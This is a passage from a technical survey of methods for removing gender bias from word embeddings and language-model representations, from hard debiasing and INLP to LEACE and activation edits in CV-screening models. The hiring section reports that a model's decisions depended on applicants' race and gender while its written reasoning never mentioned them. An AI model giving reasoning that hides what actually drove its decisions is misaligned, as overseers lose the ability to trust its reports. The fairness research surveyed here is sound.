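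This doesn't make *babysit* equally close to *grandmother* and *grandfather*, because those two words can also differ in ways that the gender direction misses. Let *grandmother* be (0.6, 0.8) and *grandfather* (−0.8, 0.6). The second step, equalise, gives both words the same non-gender part and places them symmetrically on either side of it. With μ as the average of the two vectors, and the subscript *g* marking the part of a vector that lies along the gender direction, the formulas are

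$$\nu = \mu - \mu_g, \qquad \vec{w}_{\text{new}} = \nu + \sqrt{1-\lVert\nu\rVert^2}\;\frac{\vec{w}_g - \mu_g}{\lVert \vec{w}_g - \mu_g\rVert}$$

Here μ is (−0.1, 0.7), so ν is (0, 0.7). The square root is √0.51, or 0.714, which is the length each word needs along the gender direction to have a total length of 1. *Grandmother* becomes (0.714, 0.7) and *grandfather* (−0.714, 0.7). The cosines show what each step contributes:

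| | *babysit* and *grandmother* | *babysit* and *grandfather* |
|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 0.94 | 0.35 |
| After neutralise | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| After equalise | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The same holds for any neutral word and any equalised pair, because a neutral word has no component along *g*, so its similarity to each member of the pair depends only on ν, which both members share.

Subtracting the average matters because the two words of a pair aren't always on opposite sides. In the Google News embedding, both *male* and *female* lie on the feminine side, with *female* further out. Scaling them without first subtracting the average would have given them identical vectors.

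Equalising also removes some useful distinctions. A language model should assign "grandfather a regulation" a higher probability than "grandmother a regulation", but after equalising, the vectors for "grandfather" and "grandmother" differ only in gender.

### The soft version

Soft debiasing trades off how much gender it removes against how much it changes the embedding. It looks for a single matrix *T* by which to multiply every word vector. If the columns of *W* are all the word vectors, those of *N* are the neutral ones, and *B* is the gender direction, then *T* minimises

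$$\lVert (TW)^{\top}(TW) - W^{\top}W \rVert_F^2 + \lambda\,\lVert (TN)^{\top}(TB) \rVert_F^2$$

The first term adds up the squared changes in similarity between words, and the second adds up the squared gender components that remain in neutral words. Raising λ puts more weight on removing gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues used λ = 0.2.

They describe a very large λ as equivalent to hard debiasing, but this is true only of the neutral words. The same matrix multiplies every vector, and the neutral words of a real embedding point in all directions, so a large enough λ would also remove the gender component from *king* and *queen*. Hard debiasing avoids this by treating neutral and gendered words separately.

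### Which list enters where

Hard debiasing uses a different list at each step. Hall Maudslay and colleagues give the sizes:

| Step | List | Size | What the list determines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the direction | Defining pairs | 10 pairs | Which direction counts as gender |
| Neutralise | Gender-specific words | 218 words, extended by a classifier | Which words keep their gender component |
| Equalise | Equalising pairs | 52 pairs | Which pairs become symmetrical |

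Equalise helps only the pairs on its list. If *grandmother*–*grandfather* were missing, *babysit* would stay at 0.80 and 0.60. Published lists also vary. Bolukbasi and colleagues describe an extended list of 6,449 words in their paper, but the one they released with their code has 1,441.

### What hard debiasing achieved

To test the result, Bolukbasi and colleagues used a program to rank pairs of fairly similar words in the embedding by how closely their difference pointed in the *she*–*he* direction. Ten crowd workers then judged each of the top 150 pairs. Before debiasing, most of the workers saw a stereotype in 29 pairs (19%), such as *nurse*–*surgeon* and *sewing*–*carpentry*. After hard debiasing, they saw one in 9 (6%). Workers judged about as many pairs appropriate as before, such as *ovarian cancer*–*prostate cancer*. On three standard tests of word similarity and analogies, scores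 changed by no more than 0.4 points. Soft debiasing preserved the embedding about as well but removed fewer stereotypes.

Part of this improvement follows from the method's design. The neutralise step removes the gender component from neutral words, so two of them can hardly form a *she*–*he* pair, whatever other associations they keep. All nine remaining stereotyped pairs, such as *hostess*–*bartender* and *ballerina*–*dancer*, include a word from the gender-specific list. The test therefore reveals little about bias among the neutral words, which Hall Maudslay and colleagues found were still grouped by gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked for such indirect bias only informally. *Receptionist* and *waitress* were no longer among the five occupations closest to *softball* as opposed to *football*, but *bookkeeper* still was.

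Analogies are also a problematic measure because the usual programs cannot return a word from the question, as Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) point out in *Fair is Better than Sensational*. Asked for the word that is to *woman* as *doctor* is to *man*, a program has to return something other than *doctor*. When they lifted this restriction on the standard formula, the answer changed from *gynecologist* to *doctor*, and the answer to the question in the Bolukbasi paper's title changed from *homemaker* to *computer programmer*. The search for *she*–*he* pairs likewise excludes pairs such as *doctor*–*doctor*. The restriction applied both before and after debiasing, so it can't explain the fall from 19% to 6%, but it means that the 19% doesn't measure how often the embedding ranks a stereotype above a neutral answer.

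Hall Maudslay and colleagues independently compared hard debiasing with the swapping methods and found that hard debiasing generally reduced direct bias slightly more. With a two-dimensional gender subspace, it lowered the WEAT effect size for mathematics against arts from 1.32 to −0.73 on news text and from 1.64 to 1.05 on Wikipedia. But it also damaged legitimate gender information. On analogies such as "*boy* is to *girl* as *nephew* is to *niece*", the best version of hard debiasing had an error rate of 27.1% on news text, compared with 9.3% for untreated vectors, and 18.8% on Wikipedia, compared with 8.7%. Swapping did not increase these errors.

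### A guarantee, with conditions

*Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) gives the strongest theoretical argument for projection. It proves that, under certain conditions, removing gender from the vectors is equivalent to training on unbiased text. If these conditions held, projection would achieve what augmentation attempts, without retraining.

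Their proof covers embedding methods that in effect compress a table of co-occurrence statistics, including word2vec and GloVe, two widely used ones. Let $M_{w,x}$ be the entry for word *w* near word *x*. They call *w* unbiased with respect to a list of pairs if $M_{w,x} = M_{w,y}$ for every pair (*x*, *y*) on the list. For *door* to be unbiased with respect to *male*–*female*, for example, its entries for *male* and *female* must be equal. If the vectors reproduce the table perfectly, and the vectors for words as neighbours are a scaled copy of the ordinary ones, then

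$$M_{w,x} - M_{w,y} = \lambda\,\vec{w}\cdot(\vec{x}-\vec{y})$$

where λ is now the scaling factor. Projection makes *w* perpendicular to every difference $\vec{x}-\vec{y}$ on the list, so the right side is 0 and the two entries are equal.

Hard debiasing as published does not meet the proof's conditions. It first scales all vectors to length 1, which loses information needed to reconstruct the table. It then removes only the first principal component, but the proof requires removing every direction spanned by the pair differences, up to ten for ten pairs. The proof also assumes that the embedding reproduces its table perfectly, which no real embedding does.

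Even when the conditions hold, the guarantee covers only the listed pairs. A word that is unbiased with respect to *man*–*woman* may still be biased with respect to *policeman*–*policewoman*, because the two pairs' difference vectors may not be the same. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest this is a reason debiased words can still group by gender. Someone still has to decide which words to exempt, since the definition treats the femininity of *queen* and *nurse* alike.

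### Is gender a linear subspace?

Hard debiasing assumes that gender bias forms a linear subspace, meaning a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent through the origin. There is no obvious reason a social phenomenon should have such a simple shape. *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors* (2019) supports the assumption for GloVe. It reports roughly one important gender direction and finds that other candidate subspaces look no different from random ones.

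Vargas and Cotterell (2020), in *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation*, tested the linear subspace assumption by building a non-linear version of the method. They used kernels, functions that compute similarities as if the words had moved to a higher-dimensional space, where a curved pattern can become flat, and removed the principal components in that space. The non-linear versions did no better. For careers and family in the Google News embedding, the WEAT effect size fell from 1.62 to 1.33 with the linear method and to between 1.31 and 1.32 with the three main non-linear ones. Vargas and Cotterell concluded that a linear subspace is a suitable assumption, but allowed that another non-linear method might work better.

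An effect size of 1.3 is still large, so the result does not show that a linear method captures all of the bias. The linear and non-linear versions both learned gender from the same kind of word pairs, and either could miss associations that those pairs don't reflect. Hall Maudslay and colleagues, who also included Cotterell, had reached the opposite conclusion a year earlier, that gender bias is not linear in embedding space.

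Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026), in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, help explain how both could be partly right. They removed principal components one by one from GloVe, word2vec and FastText, another embedding method. The first component accounted for about 48% of the variation among their gender pairs, and removing it brought direct bias almost to zero. That result is nearly true by definition, because direct bias is measured along a gender direction. WEAT scores changed slowly and irregularly, sometimes rising as more components were removed, so the associations WEAT measures evidently don't lie along the same few directions.

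Each additional component removed also moved the vectors further from their original positions and generally changed more of the words' nearest neighbours. The theoretical guarantee requires removing all the directions that the pairs span, so satisfying it gives a stronger result for the listed pairs but a less accurate embedding.

### Confining gender to one number

In *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018), including Kai-Wei Chang, who had helped develop hard debiasing, make two objections to the method. First, it relies on a classifier to identify gender-specific words, so the classifier's mistakes carry over into the vectors. Second, it removes gender information that fields such as medicine and social science need.

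Their alternative, gender-neutral GloVe, trains new vectors in which gender has a place of its own. Each vector *w* has a neutral part $w^{(a)}$ and a gendered part $w^{(g)}$, which in their experiments is a single number. A user can keep the last number for medical research and drop it for software that screens job applicants. Training minimises the sum of three terms:

$$J = J_G + \lambda_d J_D + \lambda_e J_E$$

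$J_G$ is the ordinary GloVe objective, which fits the vectors to the co-occurrence counts. $J_D$ pushes the gendered numbers of masculine and feminine words apart:

$$J_D = -\Big\lVert \sum_{w\in\Omega_M} w^{(g)} - \sum_{w\in\Omega_F} w^{(g)} \Big\rVert_1$$

Here $\Omega_M$ and $\Omega_F$ are lists of words that are masculine or feminine by definition. Nothing in this term stops the numbers from growing without limit, so training keeps every number between −1 and 1. $J_E$ penalises any gender left in the neutral part of the words on a third list, $\Omega_N$:

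$$J_E = \sum_{w\in\Omega_N}\left(v_g^{\top} w^{(a)}\right)^2$$

The gender direction $v_g$ is the average difference between the neutral parts of masculine and feminine words in predefined pairs. The program recalculates it at the start of each pass through the data. Both weights are 0.8.

The method replaces the classifier with three word lists, sorted by dictionary definition, but still needs the pairs. It also requires training from scratch on a large text, which *Neutralizing Gender Bias in Word Embedding with Latent Disentanglement and Counterfactual Generation* (2020) describes as difficult and expensive.

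Gender-neutral GloVe removed less gender from occupation words than hard debiasing did. The words' average component along the *he*–*she* direction was 0.080 in ordinary GloVe, 0.052 in gender-neutral GloVe and 0.019 after hard debiasing. In a coreference system tested on WinoBias, gender-neutral GloVe reduced the gap in scores between sentences that fit the stereotype and those that go against it from 30.2 points to 20.5. The gap fell to 16.1 when the number reserved for gender was left out of each vector, and to 15.7 with hard debiasing. The advantage of gender-neutral GloVe, measured in a different test, is that it keeps gender in words whose meaning includes it.

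### Re-encoding existing vectors

In *Gender-preserving Debiasing for Pre-trained Word Embeddings*, Kaneko and Bollegala (2019) aim for the same separation without retraining on the original text. They argue that the gender associations of *beard* and *bikini* are not unfair and could be useful in a recommendation system. Their method therefore sorts words into four lists: 223 feminine words, 223 masculine words, 1,031 neutral words and 166 stereotyped professions.

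An autoencoder, a neural network that learns to convert its input into another form and back again, re-encodes each vector. The encoder *E* produces the debiased vector and the decoder *D* tries to recover the original from it. Training minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

- $L_f$ and $L_m$ preserve gender. Two small networks, trained alongside the encoder, score how feminine and how masculine each encoded word is. The feminine score should be 1 for words on the feminine list and 0 for all others, and likewise for the masculine score.
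- $L_g$ removes bias. It adds up the squared gender components of the encoded neutral and stereotyped words, along a direction computed from feminine–masculine pairs.
- $L_r$ preserves meaning. It is the squared distance between each original vector and the decoder's reconstruction, $\lVert D(E(w)) - w\rVert^2$.

Both teams used SemBias, a test that Zhao and colleagues created. Each item has four word pairs, and the correct choice is the pair whose difference is most like *he*–*she*. One pair is gendered by definition (*waiter*–*waitress*), one is a stereotype (*doctor*–*nurse*) and two are unrelated to gender. The last column covers the 40 items whose definitional pairs did not appear in the training lists.

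| Vectors | Definitional pair chosen (%) | Stereotyped pair chosen (%) | Definitional pair chosen, unseen pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 80.2 | 10.9 | 57.5 |
| GloVe, hard debiasing | 84.1 | 6.4 | 25.0 |
| Gender-neutral GloVe | 97.7 | 1.4 | 75.0 |
| GloVe, autoencoder only | 82.7 | 8.2 | 62.5 |
| GloVe, gender-preserving | 84.3 | 8.0 | 65.0 |
| Gender-neutral GloVe, gender-preserving | 98.4 | 1.1 | 82.5 |

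Gender-neutral GloVe did far better than hard debiasing, but the last column is based on only two definitional pairs, each combined with 20 stereotypes. The stereotype figure for hard debiasing comes from Zhao and colleagues; Kaneko and Bollegala give 9.5, apparently because they swapped two columns.

The debiasing losses in the gender-preserving method add little. An autoencoder trained only to reconstruct GloVe vectors lowered the choice of stereotyped pairs from 10.9% to 8.2%, and adding the debiasing losses lowered it only to 8.0%. This is probably because those losses had very small weights. Kaneko and Bollegala tuned the weights on 20 words from each list and chose 1 for the reconstruction loss and 0.0001 for each of the other three, because larger values made the reconstructions worse.

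## Removing gender from the internal representations of language models

Hard debiasing edits a table with one vector per word. A transformer, the type of neural network used in BERT and current large language models, starts from such a table but then recomputes each word's vector at every layer, using information from the rest of the sentence.

Even if the embedding table is free of gender, later layers can bring it back in from the surrounding words, such as *her* in "the nurse took off her coat". Bolukbasi and colleagues could go through a vocabulary and decide which words to leave alone, but no one can do the same for sentences, because the number of possible sentences is unlimited. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment on BERT in which editing a single attention head, one of the components that pass information between words, had very little effect, while editing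 layers 7 to 10 had the most. This suggests that gender information is spread across the model.

### Subtracting a gender subspace from sentences

SentenceDebias is the closest descendant of hard debiasing. It edits the vector that a model computes for a whole sentence. Liang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations*, assume that a single gender subspace runs through all sentences. Their method has four steps:

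1. Start with a list of swap pairs, such as *man*–*woman* and *he*–*she*.
2. Find natural sentences that contain a listed word, and copy each one with the word's partner in its place.
3. Run both versions through the model and use principal component analysis to find the directions $v_1, \dots, v_k$ along which the paired vectors differ most.
4. Subtract these directions from the vector *h* of any new sentence:

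$$\hat{h} = h - \sum_{j=1}^{k}(h\cdot v_j)\,v_j$$

As with hard debiasing, the published formula for the third step would remove most of the gender difference that the step is meant to find. In this case, that is because the formula subtracts each gender's own average. The paper's algorithm uses a different subscript, which is consistent with measuring each sentence from the midpoint of its pair.

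The natural sentences came from Wikipedia, film reviews, Reddit, the scripts of *Friends* and spoken opinion videos. To find out whether this variety mattered, Liang and colleagues also tried simple templates such as "This is a man". They measured bias with the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), which applies the WEAT formula to sentences built around the test words. BERT's average absolute effect size across six gender tests was 0.354. Debiasing with templates lowered it to 0.298, and debiasing with natural sentences lowered it to 0.256.

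The method failed on some tests, which the average does not show. In the test that compares how men's and women's names are associated with career and family words, the effect size fell from 0.477 to −0.096. But when the test used words such as *man* and *woman* instead of names, it went from 0.108 to −0.437, a larger bias than before in the opposite direction.

SentenceDebias also has no list of exceptions, so it removes gender from every sentence, including ones like "she gave birth to me". Liang and colleagues skip the equalise step because they can't identify all the sentence pairs that would need it. After this debiasing, BERT's accuracy at judging whether film reviews were positive fell from 92.7% to 89.1%. Fine-tuning changes the model's vectors, so researchers have to estimate the subspace again for each new task. Researchers still use the method. Trhlik and colleagues found in 2026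 that it lowered the combined StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs score of all three BERT-type models they tried.

### Fine-tuning the model itself

Context-Debias changes the model's parameters, so nothing needs subtracting afterwards. Kaneko and Bollegala (2021), in *Debiasing Pre-trained Contextualised Embeddings*, took two lists from earlier work on word vectors, one of gendered words and one of stereotyped words such as *nurse*. From a collection of news commentary they extracted sentences with exactly one listed word, about 53,500 with a gendered word and 34,100 with a stereotyped one. They then fine-tuned the model to minimise

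$$L = \alpha \sum_{t}\sum_{x \in \Omega(t)}\sum_{a}\left(v_i(a)^{\top}E_i(t,x)\right)^2 + \beta L_{\text{reg}}$$

$E_i(t,x)$ is the vector of the stereotyped word *t* in the sentence *x* at layer *i*, and $\Omega(t)$ is the set of sentences containing *t*. $v_i(a)$ is the average vector of the gendered word *a* at layer *i*. The first term is zero when every stereotyped word's vector is perpendicular to every gendered word's vector. The second penalises changes to the model's representations of sentences that contain gendered words, so that *she* and *he* keep their meanings. The weights α and β are 0.2 and 0.8.

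Making *nurse* perpendicular to both *she* and *he* is stricter than neutrality requires. To be equally close to the two words, *nurse* only has to be perpendicular to the difference between them. The stricter condition also penalises whatever *nurse* shares with both words, such as referring to a person. The second term doesn't prevent this, because it leaves out the sentences about nurses.

The method worked best when applied to the listed words at every layer. On three SEAT tests, BERT's effect sizes fell from 1.04, 0.18 and 0.81 to 0.68, −0.09 and 0.60. RoBERTa's fell much further, from 1.21, 1.34 and 1.01 to 0.51, 0.15 and 0.02, but its average score on five language tasks dropped from 80.6 to 68.7.

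As a control, Kaneko and Bollegala also pooled the two lists and drew the "gendered" and "stereotyped" words at random from the pool. RoBERTa's average score on the language tasks fell to 66.5, so fine-tuning alone probably caused most of the drop. But the random lists also lowered two of RoBERTa's three effect sizes, to 0.40 and 0.39.

A test of inference gave a similar result. BERT had to classify a sentence about, say, a doctor buying a car as neither implying nor contradicting one about a woman buying a car. The average probability it assigned to the right answer rose from 82.3% to 87.8% with the proper lists and to 85.8% with the scrambled ones. Kaneko and Bollegala conclude that careful selection of the words is essential. It did help on this test, but the scrambled lists achieved more than half of the gain.

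### Learning which directions to remove

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) uses a classifier to find out where gender is, so the tester doesn't need to choose word pairs that represent it. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, start with vectors that already have gender labels. They train a linear classifier, which predicts gender from a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector. If *w* is the list of weights, they remove the direction the classifier relied on from each vector *x*:

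$$x_{\text{new}} = x - \frac{w\cdot x}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

The classifier now gives every vector a score of zero. But a new classifier trained on the edited vectors can usually still predict gender to some extent from other directions, so the procedure repeats until new classifiers do no better than guessing.

The first experiment, on GloVe word vectors, shows that learned directions can work better than chosen ones. At first, a linear classifier could separate masculine-leaning from feminine-leaning words perfectly. Removing ten directions given by the word pairs of Bolukbasi and colleagues lowered its accuracy to 80.7%, whereas removing ten learned directions lowered it to 54.4%. After 35 rounds of removing learned directions, accuracy fell to 49.3%, although a small neural network could still recover gender 85% of the time.

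Ravfogel and colleagues then applied INLP to BERT's vectors for the Bias in Bios biographies. They measured bias by the gap in true positive rate between women and men. For surgeons, this is the share of female surgeons whom the classifier recognises as surgeons minus the same share for male surgeons. They combined the gaps for all 28 professions by taking their root mean square. INLP cut this figure from 0.184 to 0.095, while accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

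That loss isn't surprising, since they used 300 classifiers and BERT's vectors have only 768 dimensions. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, showed that most of the rounds may be unnecessary. On word vectors, removing the single direction between the average masculine and average feminine vectors hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the words' neighbours less. INLP achieved better WEAT scores, though, so the additional rounds had some effect on bias.

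### LEACE: one formula instead of many rounds

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, worked out exactly what an edit must achieve to hide a label from linear classifiers. Let *X* be the vector and *Z* the gender label. No linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if every number in the vector has zero covariance with the label, which is the same as saying that the two genders have the same average vector:

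$$\text{Cov}(X,Z)=0 \iff \mathbb{E}[X \mid Z=\text{female}] = \mathbb{E}[X \mid Z=\text{male}]$$

A linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average vector. If women and men have the same average vector, their average scores will therefore be equal, whatever the classifier's weights.

Many edits satisfy this condition. LEACE is the one that changes the vectors least, measured by average squared distance:

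$$r(x) = x - W^{+}P\,W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X])$$

*W* rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in all directions. *P* keeps only the part that covaries with the label, which lies along a single direction when there are two genders. $W^{+}$ reverses the rescaling, and the formula subtracts the result from *x*.

The rescaling lets LEACE remove gender while changing the vectors less than ordinary projection does. Suppose each person's vector has two numbers. The first is the person's seniority, plus 1 for a woman or minus 1 for a man, and the second is seniority alone. There are as many women as men, and the two groups are equally senior on average. A woman with a seniority of 3 has the vector (4, 3). The average woman and the average man differ only in the first number, so ordinary projection deletes it and leaves (0, 3). LEACE uses the correlation between the two numbers to subtract only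 the part due to gender, which leaves (3, 3).

LEACE's guarantee does not mean that gender can never be recovered after erasure. Suppose the one remaining number is −2 or 2 for men and −1 or 1 for women. Both averages are 0, so LEACE's condition holds, but ignoring the minus signs reveals everyone's gender. Even a linear rule can do better than chance, since classifying numbers above 1.5 as men and the rest as women gets three of the four cases right. The guarantee applies to the average loss a classifier minimises in training, such as log loss, not to its accuracy. It also holds exactly only for the data used to compute the formula. Belrose and colleagues suspect that hiding a label from every non-linear classifier without destroying other information is intractable in general. *Shielded Representations* (2023) extends INLP towards this goal by following the gradients of neural network classifiers.

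Because LEACE removes so little, Belrose and colleagues can apply it at every layer of a model, a method they call concept scrubbing. They compute the formula for the first layer, pass the edited vectors on, compute the formula for the second layer, and so on. Computing all the formulas from the unedited model could fail, since an edit at one layer changes what reaches the next. They demonstrated concept scrubbing on the LLaMA and Pythia language models with parts of speech, not gender.

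For gender, they used the same biographies as INLP:

| Method | Directions removed | Profession accuracy | True positive rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | up to 300 | 80.9% → 75.2% | 0.184 → 0.095 |
| LEACE | 1 | 79.3% → 77.3% | 0.198 → 0.084 |
| LEACE, profession classifier refitted | 1 | 79.3% → 78.1% | 0.198 → 0.158 |

In the last row, refitting the profession classifier brought back about two thirds of the gap that LEACE had closed. This is a problem because in practice people train new classifiers on a model's vectors.

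A theorem in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests why. Suppose that 80% of the women in a dataset and 20% of the men are nurses, that everyone else is a surgeon, and that one number in each person's vector is 1 for nurses and 0 for surgeons. That number averages 0.8 for women and 0.2 for men. An eraser can make both averages 0.5 by subtracting 0.3 from every woman's number and adding 0.3 to every man's. But female nurses then have 0.7 and male nurses 1.3, so a nurse's gender is now easy to read from this number.

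He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable when a binary task and a binary attribute are associated. An edit cannot hide gender from linear classifiers both overall and within each profession unless it also removes all linear information about profession. They tested this on photographs of faces and chest X-rays, but the proof doesn't depend on the kind of data. Ravfogel and colleagues had anticipated this problem, and in their biography experiments they trained each INLP classifier on people from a single, randomly chosen profession.

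### Where the gender labels come from

Neither INLP nor LEACE needs a list of gendered words, but both need examples with a gender label, and somebody has to supply these.

For word vectors, Ravfogel and colleagues derived the labels from a single swap pair. They ranked 150,000 words along the *he*–*she* direction and took the 7,500 furthest towards each end. Hard debiasing would delete that direction, whereas INLP uses it to sort words into groups and then searches for anything else that distinguishes them. One pair of pronouns can therefore lead to many directions that no word list specifies. Any error in the *he*–*she* direction also carries over into the labels.

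For biographies, the gender labels come with the dataset, and INLP can be compared directly with a list-based method. Bias in Bios deleted all names and pronouns from the text before training a classifier on word vectors, but the gap in true positive rates for a profession still had a correlation of 0.71 with the share of women in it. INLP left the names and pronouns in place and reduced the correlation from 0.896 to 0.425. Biographies evidently contain many signs of gender besides names and pronouns, and labels let a program find them.

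The disadvantage is that an eraser also removes information that happens to correlate with gender in the labelled examples. If most of the women in the sample are nurses, the direction it removes will partly represent nursing. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore warn that the method assumes a large sample that resembles the data people will later use it on. An unbalanced sample of biographies is much harder to notice than a bad entry in a word list, which anyone who reads the list can see.

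Labels are also harder to provide for models that generate text. A biography has one vector and one label, but a generative model computes a vector for every word at every layer, and it isn't clear what gender label the word *managed* should have in a job application.

### Editing models that screen job applicants

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) avoided this problem by averaging over all the words in a text. They wanted to know whether a language model would treat two applicants differently if their CVs differed only in name and pronouns, and whether editing the model could prevent this.

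The study used 111 real CVs from people in information technology and gave each one names and pronouns that signalled a Black or White, male or female applicant. The model had to decide whether to interview the person. Bias is the difference in interview rates between groups. Every prompt also contained one of four warnings against discrimination, from a short reminder of the law to a three-paragraph statement on fairness.

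In a simple version of the task, the warnings worked and the models showed almost no bias. Karvonen and Marks then made the prompts more realistic by adding a company's name, its locations and a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of applicants. Despite the same warnings, differences of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always favouring Black applicants over White ones and women over men. The gender differences were generally smaller than the racial ones.

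Two of the four warnings explicitly ruled out favouring disadvantaged groups, so the models weren't exploiting a gap in the instructions. The bias also didn't come from the diversity statements on Meta's careers page, since deleting them made little difference. Asking for reasons didn't reveal the bias either. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet chose to interview Black and female applicants 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Its decision depended on the applicant's identity for 63 CVs, but its written reasoning didn't mention race or gender for any of them.

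Other studies have found the same direction of bias. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 13 models for gender bias and reports that its direction reversed between older and newer generations. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) gave five models Japanese CVs, and the CVs with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale. Telling the models to ignore the applicant's name and gender barely reduced the gap.

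Karvonen and Marks made their edit as follows. They collected the model's activations, its internal vectors, on a set of synthetic decision scenarios in which names, pronouns or explicit statements identify the person's race and gender. At each layer they subtracted the average activation for one gender from the average for the other, divided each number by its standard deviation, and rescaled the result to a unit vector *u*. They then computed *b*, the midpoint between the two averages along *u*. While the model runs, the edit moves every activation *v* to this midpoint:

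$$v' = v - (v\cdot u - b)\,u$$

Race has its own direction, and the edit applies to every word at every layer. Moving activations to the midpoint was safer than deleting the direction, which left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. The midpoint method also works without knowing which gender a model favours. But it lacks LEACE's guarantee. Because of the division by standard deviations, *u* doesn't generally point from one average to the other, so some difference between the averages can remain.

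Removing the direction still reduced bias to below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually below 1, in all four models with public weights, the only ones the researchers could edit. Removing the direction found in the short synthetic scenarios also reduced bias on real CVs. For race, this worked even when the only clue was membership of a college's alumni network, which removing names would miss. The researchers did not run an equivalent test for gender.

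The side effects varied between models. The table shows accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and the share of applicants accepted in the realistic setting.

| Model | MMLU | Applicants accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

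Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to the correction of bias. This is implausible for Gemma-3 12B, whose overall acceptance rate rose by 13.5 points. Closing its 11-point gap entirely by accepting more of the disfavoured group would have raised that rate by only about 5.5 points. The edit seems to have made the model more lenient in general.

### Steering, and other ways to find a direction

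Activation steering is closely related to this edit. It adds a direction to the model's activations, scaled by an amount and sign that the tester chooses. Much of the recent work on steering again uses contrasting pairs to find the direction. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) applies the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues almost unchanged to a language model's vectors for pairs such as "He is" and "She is". Reducing one targeted bias this way can make others worse, a risk noted in the paper's subtitle.

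The pairs can also contrast something other than men and women. *LoRA for Gender-Inclusive Rewriting and Activation Steering for Counter-Narrative Generation* (2026) pairs biased sentences with inclusive rewrites of them, so the direction runs from biased to inclusive language. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (2026) studies models that rank documents for a search and computes directions between male and female, male and neutral, and female and neutral.

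Karvonen and Marks also tried to use sparse features to predict which models would become biased in realistic settings. These features come from a second network trained to break activations down into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. Models whose decisions were influenced by more features related to race or gender tended to show more bias later. But they tested only a few models, and an attempt to predict which of the four warnings would fail gave inconsistent results.

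Findings also differ on which text gives the best direction. In *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, Xiao and Li (2026) studied Spanish and French, in which every noun, including words for objects, is grammatically masculine or feminine. They wanted a direction for grammatical gender alone, without social associations, and fixed templates gave a cleaner one than sentences from Wikipedia. Liang and colleagues found the opposite with SentenceDebias, but they wanted to capture all the forms gender takes in ordinary writing, most of which Xiao and Li wanted to exclude.

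Xiao and Li also compared three ways to compute the direction from the same vectors. The difference between the masculine and feminine averages did better than two kinds of trained classifier. Their labels came from lists of about 6,000 nouns in each language, which a language model drafted and they then filtered by hand.

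## Constraining what the model outputs

The argument for constraining a model's output is that a link between *nurse* and *she* inside the model harms nobody until the model mislabels a photograph or mistranslates a sentence, so developers should control the predictions directly. Developers then don't need to know where the model stores gender, and many of these methods work on a trained model without retraining it. But constraining outputs requires a definition of fairness, and the methods differ mainly in the definition they use.

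### Keeping to the ratio in the training data

The least demanding definition is that a model should not be more skewed than its training data. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, turned this into a method a year before they introduced WinoBias. They worked with models that label photographs, not with language models. In their first dataset, imSitu, each photograph comes with an activity and the people or things involved in it, including the agent, the person who performs the activity. For an activity *v*, the bias towards men is the share of men among its agents:

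$$b(v,\text{man}) = \frac{c(v,\text{man})}{c(v,\text{man}) + c(v,\text{woman})}$$

where *c* counts photographs. Let $b^*$ be this share in the training labels and $\tilde b$ the share in the model's predictions for new photographs. If $g_v$ is the gender that is more common with *v* in training, the average bias amplification over all activities *V* is

$$\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V}\left(\tilde b(v,g_v) - b^*(v,g_v)\right)$$

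Women were 67% of the people cooking in the training photographs and 84% in the trained model's predictions, an amplification of 0.17. Amplification averaged 0.05 over 212 activities and tended to be greater for activities with a strong skew in training. Men were 88% of the people tuning something in the training photographs and 100% in the predictions.

The method, Reducing Bias Amplification, limits each activity's ratio to a margin γ around the training ratio:

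$$b^* - \gamma \;\le\; \frac{M}{M+W} \;\le\; b^* + \gamma$$

*M* and *W* are the numbers of men and women the model predicts as agents of the activity across the whole test set. With γ at 0.05, the share of men among cooks must fall between 28% and 38%.

Normally the model labels each photograph separately, choosing the labels *y* with the highest score *f*. The constraint ties the photographs together, because changing one label changes the ratio, and no computer can try every combination of labels for thousands of photographs. Zhao and colleagues therefore used Lagrangian relaxation, which replaces each strict limit with a price for exceeding it:

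$$L(\lambda, y) = \sum_i f(y^i, i) - \sum_j \lambda_j\Big(A_j \sum_i y^i - b_j\Big)$$

The bracket is the amount by which the predictions violate limit *j*, and $\lambda_j$ is the price, which cannot be negative. All prices start at zero, and the algorithm repeats two steps:

1. Keep the prices fixed and relabel each photograph separately, choosing the labels with the best score after prices.
2. Raise the price of every limit that the new labels violate, and lower the price of every limit they meet with room to spare.

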